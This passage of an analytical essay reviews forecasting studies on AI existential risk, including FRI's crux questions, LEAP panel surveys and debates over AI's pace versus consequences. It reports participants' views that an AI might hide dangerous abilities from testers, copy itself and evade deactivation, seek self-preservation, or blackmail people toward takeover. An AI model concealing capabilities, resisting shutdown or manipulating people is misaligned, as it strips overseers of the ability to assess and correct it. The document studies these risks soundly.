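A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried. Only a no would narrow the gap. FRI's compromise probability of a yes is about 22%, which makes the expected fall in disagreement 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as about 1.2 percentage points, which is 5.35% of 22.7. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a narrowing of about 1.0 point.

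Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities we use. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the average gap after the answer is 22.7 points, the same as now, because nobody can coherently expect their own estimate to go down on average, and Blake's barely moves. With Blake's 15%, the average gap is 20.9 points, so Blake expects Yael to become less worried by 2030. FRI's figure is a compromise between the two.

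Participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Kim, a skeptic, would have raised their risk estimate from 0.02% to 5%, while Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to do these things would be foolish to show its abilities to testers, so a model that showed them would probably be safe.

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including the ones about economic growth and mandatory testing. Many participants thought growth of 4% would be neither very surprising nor clearly connected to catastrophe. Regulation did matter to some participants, though. When FRI asked whether the US government would adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies, the median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if it did and 27.8% if it didn't. Poor wording may explain some of the other zeros.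 Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals, yet a question about published demonstrations of this scored zero. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce.

Each side's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics' question was about the superforecasters from the tournament, and it scored 1.15% of the maximum for the median skeptic. The concerned participants' question was about the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, and it scored 2.43% for the median concerned participant. The question about alignment researchers scored zero for the median skeptic and was the most likely to widen the gap between the groups. Gus, a skeptic, said these researchers seemed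 to think very differently, so a change in their views might be no reason to change one's own.

The participants probably meant that people whose reasoning they respected would change their minds only if something important had happened, not that they themselves would copy their friends. This makes the questions informative but not very useful, since they don't identify the evidence that would change those people's minds.

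Scores are somewhat better when each person chooses their own best question, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned participants and 9.5% for the skeptics. A concerned participant whose risk estimate is 25% would get a score of 5.3% from an event with a 20% chance of happening if their estimate would fall to about 6% when it happened and rise to just under 30% when it didn't. Most of the disagreement would remain in 2030.

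### Why a skeptic cannot expect a large change

Arithmetic limits how much a skeptic can expect to move, so these low scores aren't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. P(U) can't be smaller than P(C) × P(U|C), so someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to learning something that would raise it to 20%. A skeptic who saw a good chance of agreeing with the concerned group by 2030 would already need a much higher estimate.

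One skeptic caught this mistake in their own forecast during the project. Their estimate was 0.000001%, and they said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. Then they realized that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and raised it tenfold.

Concerned participants have more room to expect a large change in their estimates. Someone at 20% could coherently give an 80% chance to ending up near 0.1%, if they expected to become almost certain of catastrophe otherwise. The median answers were far from this. One reason may be that events before 2030 can reveal only so much about the following seventy years. Another may be that nobody thought of the right questions. The example of Alice and Bob shows that one question could in principle account for much of a large disagreement, but none of the 37 questions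 did so for the typical pair in this group.

### What events had answered by December 2026

The mathematics question now has an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of it on November 20, 2026, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. FRI left the formal ruling to a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers.

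The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned participants 10%, so the result favors the skeptics' forecasts by two to one. According to their median answers, a yes should leave the concerned participants' estimate at 20% and the skeptics' at 0.12%, the same medians the groups had at the end of the project in 2023. However, the participants were considering a yes at any time up to 2030, and a proof three years before the deadline may justify a bigger change than they had in mind.

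The coding crux is whether AI can reliably write long, bug-free programs. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but only about half the time, so the result doesn't settle the crux. A yes would not change the median skeptic's estimate. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 25% after a yes and 16% after a no.

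The best crux resolves yes only if an evaluator finds that a model has all three abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A model that can do this might well be able to steal computing power, but the result isn't enough for a yes because it doesn't establish that the model could copy itself and evade deactivation in the real world. If no evaluator finds all three abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate should fall to 19.4%.

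### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The groups disagreed about what would happen next and how soon.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. (The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.) These were the median probabilities:

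| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned participants gave a 40% chance of such an outcome within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The concerned group placed most of its probability in this century, while the skeptics spread theirs over many centuries.

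This near agreement covers very different outcomes. For the period before 2100, the skeptics gave their highest probabilities to people living badly, for example under a surveillance state that uses AI. They put the chance of very low well-being from human misuse of AI at 4%, twice the concerned group's figure. The concerned participants were much more worried about extinction, giving a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause it by 2100, compared with the skeptics' 0.02%. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain this gap either. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

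FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned participants and 2450 for the skeptics, and three skeptics said it would never happen. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still require people for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would need much better robots to control the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned participants. The concerned participants replied that AI could pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for it, and that human-level AI would speed up AI research.

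The 405-year gap is hard to interpret because the question about AI displacing humans is vague. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether it would count as displacement if people willingly deferred to AI advisers that served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AI. The commenter shared most of the concerned group's views but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the study's focus on extinction might be misleading.

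Much of the remaining argument was about what an advanced AI would want. Gus thought it might have any attitude toward people, from benevolence to hatred, and put the chance that it would seek their extinction at 15%. Skeptics added that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that a system trained on human data would probably pick up human values. Concerned participants answered that an AI could imitate human behavior in training without sharing the motives behind it, and could wipe people out as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. They also argued about how hard it would be for an AI to reach everyone. Claire, a skeptic, mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Pascal, a concerned participant, expected the AI to spend years building economic power first, and few people to live anywhere so remote by then.

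The two sides also disagreed about explosive economic growth, meaning a year by 2070 in which the world economy was at least 15% above its previous peak. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the skeptical group, and every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. Members of each group also disagreed among themselves about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Vincent would have raised his risk estimate to 60%, because he thought AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would have lowered hers to 1%, partly because FRI's rules excluded production by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

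### What each side counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement comes from beliefs that have little to do with AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that alarming theories often prove wrong. Blake's examples included the Y2K bug and predictions of disaster from overpopulation. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but skeptics applied this standard to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

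The groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments. Most skeptics would not be much moved by a better argument that AI systems will seek power, but would take notice if a real system did. This is why the METR question mattered to them and a theoretical solution to alignment did not. That solution would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate to 2%.

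Each side thought the other's scenario required too many things to happen. Teshi, a concerned participant, said the skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. Soares had made the same objection to Carlsmith's six premises.

A recorded call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how hard the disagreement was to resolve. Blake accepted that present safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. Wesley could not see how these beliefs were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to the many outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and pointed out that humans aren't alive in most random arrangements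 of atoms.

Wesley was right that unforeseen outcomes aren't necessarily good. But the future won't be a random arrangement of atoms either, since billions of people will be trying to stay alive. The two agreed that this was probably their main disagreement, but neither could turn it into a question that could be answered by 2030.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the others. FRI drew it from participants' comments and didn't test it separately, so it's unclear whether the differences come from training, personality, social pressure or something else. FRI also didn't check whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than those who don't.

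### Ten minutes or an hour

The crux scores all depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. FRI asked most of the questions as "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each, and four as longer forecasts of about an hour. Some questions appeared in both forms, including the one about evaluators. Another was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second at least ten times as bad.

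With ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened and 23.3% if they didn't. With an hour, the figures were 17% and 23.4%, so the disasters now lowered the estimate instead of raising it. Both answers make sense, since disasters would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting in time. Individual estimates of the risk if the disasters happened ranged from 6% to 90%. If more thought can reverse the direction of an event's effect on a forecast, the exact scores of the other flash questions deserve little trust.

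Participants also misjudged their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would not change their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started paying attention to AI. They may have judged each policy correctly but underestimated the combined effect of many signs that governments cared.

The wording of the questions also made some answers hard to interpret. A forecast of the risk if the government regulates AI could describe the effect of the regulations or a world in which AI had become alarming enough for the government to act. FRI thinks most people meant the latter, so the answers are not a good basis for deciding which policies would make AI safer. People may also have imagined different events. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture a system fighting off governments,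 while a skeptic may picture a laboratory result that only technically qualifies. They could then seem to disagree about how to react, even if they would react the same way to the same event.

FRI dropped only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts, which either broke the law of total probability or implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. But four of the 13 were for the skeptics' best question, whether superforecasters would change their minds. With only eleven people in each group, much of the ranking of questions could also be luck. When FRI repeatedly drew new samples from the same participants, the best question ranked above any given other question only about 75% of the time, and most of the skeptics' lower-ranked questions could not be put in order.

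FRI also asked about each crux separately, and participants never gave forecasts for combinations of them. If evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, it is more likely that AI can also write and deploy better AI, so the effects of the two discoveries would overlap and their scores can't simply be added. Several surprises at once might also move people much further than any one of them would alone.

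## Surveys and debates of 2025 and 2026: the pace of AI or its consequences

The skeptics and the concerned participants of 2023 both expected AI to outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking by 2100, yet their median risk estimates ended up more than 150-fold apart. They may have differed mainly about pace, in which case a skeptic who came to expect powerful AI soon would start to worry too. Or they may have differed about consequences, and would still disagree even if they shared the same timeline. The distinction matters to anyone forming an estimate because we can check forecasts of AI progress every few months, but can't yet check what an AI far more capable than people would do.

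In 2025 METR and FRI asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up about threefold before 2029. That meant two years in which effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, grew as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups then assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, with nearly all the change coming from the superforecasters.

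Participants in the pilot also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, a ratio of at least 36 to 1. Both groups' estimates rose by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, so the ratio stayed roughly the same. Most of the experts thought such a speed-up would mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the world. The superforecasters doubted that even AGI would do so, because of physical limits and human intervention. The pilot had only 18 participants, so it is weak evidence, but it clearly suggests that the groups disagree more about AI's consequences than about its pace.

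### What a larger panel expects

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Panelists answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

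| Catastrophe from AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is highest for 2030, probably because AI in the slow scenario has hardly any time to become dangerous by then. By 2100, a world where progress was slow in the 2020s has had seventy more years to catch up.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into taking precautions before a tenth of humanity died. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report had disagreed on much the same question when assessing his premise that a failure would grow until humanity permanently lost power.

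Experts and superforecasters mostly expect a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A panelist can therefore think harm from AI is more likely than not and still put catastrophe at 2%, if they trust people to respond to smaller disasters before a catastrophe happens.

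The experts' 10% under rapid progress is lower than the 12% that AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave for a catastrophe of the same size without assuming rapid progress. The newer figure is lower even though AI has advanced quickly since 2022, most likely because FRI asked different people. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, while the panel includes economists and others with no particular connection to AI safety. A reader's estimate can therefore depend as much on which experts they consult as on which scenario those experts assume.

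The threshold of 10% of the population also leaves out existential catastrophes that don't involve mass death. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Few people would call that an existential catastrophe by itself, but someone who mainly fears permanent oppression will find that figure more worrying than the death tolls.

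### How much of the gap pace could explain

Suppose everyone accepted the panel's medians for 2100 and disagreed only about how fast AI will advance. Leaving out the possibilities in between, each person's estimate would be

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(rapid) × 10%.

Someone certain of slow progress would say 2% and someone certain of rapid progress would say 10%. Everyone else would fall between them, so no two estimates could differ by more than a factor of five. Less extreme disagreements about pace produce much smaller gaps. If one person gave rapid progress an 80% chance and another gave it a 20% chance, their estimates would be 8.4% and 3.6%, which differ by a factor of only 2.3.

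The 2023 groups finished at 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of 167. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of five accounts for about 31% of that gap, and only if one side is sure of rapid progress and the other of slow progress. On these numbers, most of the disagreement must be about something other than the pace of AI up to 2030.

That conclusion has several weak points. The panel estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, while the 2023 project asked about extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Pace might matter more for extinction, since killing everyone probably takes a far more capable AI than killing a tenth. The panel's experts are also a much more varied group than the 22 people in the 2023 project. And an individual panelist's view can differ widely from the median. One could give 60% under rapid progress and 3% under slow progress, a twentyfold difference.

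The scenarios also describe only what AI can do by 2030. Someone who picks the slow scenario may expect AGI in 2035 or never. At the other end, AI that surpasses the best humans by 2030 might stay near that level for years or might soon build something vastly more capable. The panel's 10% covers both possibilities, but people who fear a runaway rise in intelligence have the second in mind. A wider range of scenarios could therefore produce a ratio bigger than five.

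The tournament's follow-up survey, which did ask about extinction, found roughly similar multiples, though for a different scenario. The superforecasters' estimate was a little over four times as high when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the experts' was three times as high.

### Splitting a disagreement into its parts

Economists have the same difficulty. A forecast of economic growth in 2050 depends on how capable the forecaster expects AI to become and how they expect capable AI to affect the economy, so two people's forecasts can differ because they disagree about either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the two separately. Each person gave the chances of slow, moderate and rapid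 AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy in each case.

In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%.

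With answers in this form, researchers can use a variance decomposition, which works out how much of the spread in people's forecasts comes from each ingredient. The variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Take four imaginary forecasters who all expect 2% annual growth without rapid AI progress. Two of them give rapid progress a 20% chance, and two give it 60%. Within each pair, one expects growth of 3% if progress is rapid and the other expects 7%. Their overall growth forecasts are:

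| | 3% growth if rapid | 7% growth if rapid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of rapid progress | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 60% chance of rapid progress | 2.6% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Average | 2.4% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

The variance of the four forecasts is 1.16. The averages in the right-hand column differ only because of beliefs about pace, and their variance is 0.36, or 31% of the total. The averages in the bottom row differ only because of beliefs about effects, and their variance is 0.64, or 55%. The remaining 14% comes from multiplying the two beliefs, since the probability of rapid progress changes a forecast more when the forecaster expects huge effects. In this invented group, agreeing on the effects would narrow the gap between the forecasts more than agreeing on the pace.

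For the real forecasts, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI. Cunningham, another economist, had earlier argued that the main source of disagreement was the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within each group of experts than between groups, so whether someone is an economist or works at an AI company is a fairly weak guide to their forecast.

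The economists' forecasts were modest. Under rapid progress, they expected annual growth of 3.5%, compared with a median of 2.5% across all scenarios. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The concerned participants of 2023 had given a 43% chance of explosive growth, meaning 15% or more in a year. Most economists evidently don't expect anything like that, even if AI becomes better than people at most tasks.

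People may disagree about catastrophe for a different reason. Respondents were told that the survey's scenarios described what AI can do, not how widely it is used. A forecaster who thinks companies will take thirty years to adopt a new system is therefore counted as disagreeing about effects, although most people would call that a disagreement about pace. Slow adoption limits economic growth almost by definition, but it offers much less protection against a dangerous system inside the laboratory that built it.

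Variance is also a poor measure of disagreement about very small probabilities. Among estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30%, nearly all the variance comes from the 30%, and the tenfold difference between the other two hardly affects it. Decomposing the variance in percentage points would mostly explain why a few people are extremely worried. Using logarithms would give much more weight to disagreements among skeptics and might reveal a different main cause. Growth forecasts are closer together, so the choice of scale matters less for them.

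Pace and consequences are also harder to separate when the question is about catastrophe. The panelists who thought rapid progress was more dangerous argued that it leaves less time to solve problems, so in their view AI's consequences depend partly on how fast it arrives.

### Checking the forecasts of pace

LEAP's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked panelists how quickly AI would advance on METR's measure of task length, which is the time a skilled person needs for the longest software tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. The question used an 80% rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

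On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year. With more than seven months left in the year, AI needed to improve by only 10% to reach the experts' forecast and 13% to reach the superforecasters'.

METR's November 2026 figure of up to 27 hours is not directly comparable, because it uses a 50% success rate and a new set of harder tasks. A model can handle much longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time. Still, it would be surprising if the best result at an 80% success rate were below 3.5 hours at the end of the year. The November figure also suggests that, at least in software, AI is near or beyond the slow scenario's threshold of doing half of all day-long jobs, although that scenario also covers robots and has conditions on cost and reliability.

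Panelists seem to have underestimated AI progress, as the tournament's participants did in 2022. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only six minutes apart, too close to show which group judges the pace of AI better.

Superforecasters and experts now agree about more distant dates as well. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In the eighth wave, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The two studies defined advanced AI differently and asked different people, which may explain some of the change. Even so, the claim that superforecasters are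 less worried than experts because they expect slower progress now needs newer evidence than the tournament.

Readers surprised by AI's speed can use the panel's figures to judge how much to change their estimates. Moving from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would raise the median expert's estimate for 2100 by eight percentage points. Someone who jumps from 1% to 50% after a run of impressive results must also have changed their mind about what AI would do.

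### Two pictures of what AI is

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI researchers about the beliefs behind their attitudes to risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers tended to fall into two patterns.

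One camp of survey respondents sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other camp sees advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expects it to develop drives for self-preservation. The first camp wants AGI sooner than the second does. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

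The camps differ about both pace and consequences. Academics rated the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about 3.18 on average, and safety researchers rated it 1.86. Academics averaged 2.93 on whether we can always turn AI off, and safety researchers averaged 1.29. The two groups were much closer on whether advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation, at 3.35 and 3.71. Many academics apparently think such drives are fairly likely but expect people to cope with them. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them responded, so the exact gaps mean little.

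Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety. Only 21% said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as power and self-preservation, and much of Carlsmith's third premise depends on it. Respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

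Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who find AI risk alarming read more about it and sometimes make it their job. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship devoted to the subject.

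Field also randomly assigned respondents a short passage to read, either a warning about AI by a leading computer scientist or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance. A five-minute passage is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds. The skeptics of 2023 had a much stronger test, spending a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their views barely changed.

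### What people argue about in public

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in podcast conversations instead of surveys. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. The researchers then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

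For each contradictory pair, the models looked for the premises on which the two speakers clashed and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7% and values 11.1%. Facts made up only 19.0%, although they were the most common kind of premise. Optimists and pessimists mostly accepted the same account of present AI, and both thought extinction would be terrible.

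These shares fit the view that consequences matter more than pace, but they don't measure it directly. The scheme counts any claim about the future as a forecast, including Yann LeCun's prediction that everyone will have an AI assistant able to block manipulation by other AI systems. That prediction is about how society will defend itself, not the pace of AI, so the share of roots about pace alone must be smaller than 25.7%.

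Counting disagreements also doesn't show how much each one matters. When the researchers compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, the models found that four of their disagreements depended on another, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. A large part of an argument can depend on a single question about pace, even if most of the disagreements listed are about something else.

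Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. Classifying a clash between two arguments as "causal" or "forecast" takes more judgment than extracting the arguments, and the podcast's guests are not a random sample. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Still, the participants in the 2023 project also argued mostly about how the world works.

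Researchers' attitudes to policy are a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published in November, Sandle (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because they put the chance of extinction at 30%, or because they put it at 1% and think that is far too high. Others may care mainly about jobs or the concentration of power.

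### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two essays from April 2025 came to represent opposing views of AI's future. *AI 2027* came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the more worried reviewers of Carlsmith's report. It described a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adapt slowly to new technology.

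In November 2025 authors from both sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of strong AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might keep failing at everyday tasks and that strong AGI might not come this decade. They considered alignment unsolved and opposed putting AI in charge of critical systems. They wanted developers to be more open, and governments to be able to notice if a company secretly set off a runaway improvement in AI.

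The main remaining disagreement was about how much AI would change the world and how quickly. The *AI 2027* side thought AI would probably transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI could do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change on the scale of electricity or the internet.

The two sides in the joint essay seem to disagree about pace, which is the opposite of what most of the surveys found. They agree that strong AGI would not be normal, but they may still disagree about how likely it would be to kill everyone. One person could accept that statement and put the risk at 2%, while another could put it at 60%. The joint essay narrowed the disagreement to something events can test, but it did not establish that the two sides would give similar estimates if strong AGI arrived tomorrow.

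In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal assumes that people can choose the pace of AI and that extra years would make the outcome safer. The optimists and pessimists on FRI's panel both thought extra years would make it safer too.

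Kapoor and Narayanan have also shifted their views. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They observe that AI is improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. If AI started to beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, that gap would have narrowed a great deal. Assuming this result also brought the experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot close to agreement about the speed of AI progress, though they still disagreed widely about what would follow.

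## Whether this century is the most influential one

If superintelligence arrives within a decade or two and settles humanity's future, people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than almost anyone else who will ever live. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this claim long before the current debate about AI. In 1984 he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in 2011 he gave the idea its name when he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors, and that if they acted wisely, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. According to the EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry, Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, have also explicitly endorsed the hypothesis.

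Parfit said little to defend the claim. William MacAskill (2020) stated it precisely in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and concluded that it was probably false. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, cares about the distant future as much as Parfit did, so his doubts don't come from indifference to it.

### What "influential" means

MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending one unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it for later. His version of the hypothesis is that we are among the most influential people ever (for example, in the top million), out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

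MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether someone who wants to help the distant future should spend money now or invest it and leave it to people who share their values. At a 5% real return, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, its share of the world economy also grows sevenfold over that time. Spending now is therefore better only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good. He also counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment.

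The most dangerous century is not necessarily the most influential on this definition. People living in it might be unable to reduce the danger, or people in a later century might be able to do more about theirs.

The most eventful century isn't necessarily the most influential. More may have happened in the 20th century than in the 17th, but the world had about a fifth as many people in the 17th, so one person might have been able to make more of a difference then. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have had a chance to shape the whole future of the species without any way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential, because no one could have used the opportunity on purpose.

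The hypothesis would be true if either of two views of the future were correct. One is the time of perils, the temporary danger that Ord expects and Thorstad doubts. The other is value lock-in, in which a new technology soon lets whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. That could make the century decisive even if nobody died. MacAskill associates the lock-in view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect a superintelligence to improve itself rapidly until its goals, or its controllers' goals, determine everything that follows.

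### The odds against being special

MacAskill starts from a principle that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Before considering evidence about their place in history, people should think of themselves as chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. If n people ever live, the prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n. Similarly, a randomly chosen Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland.

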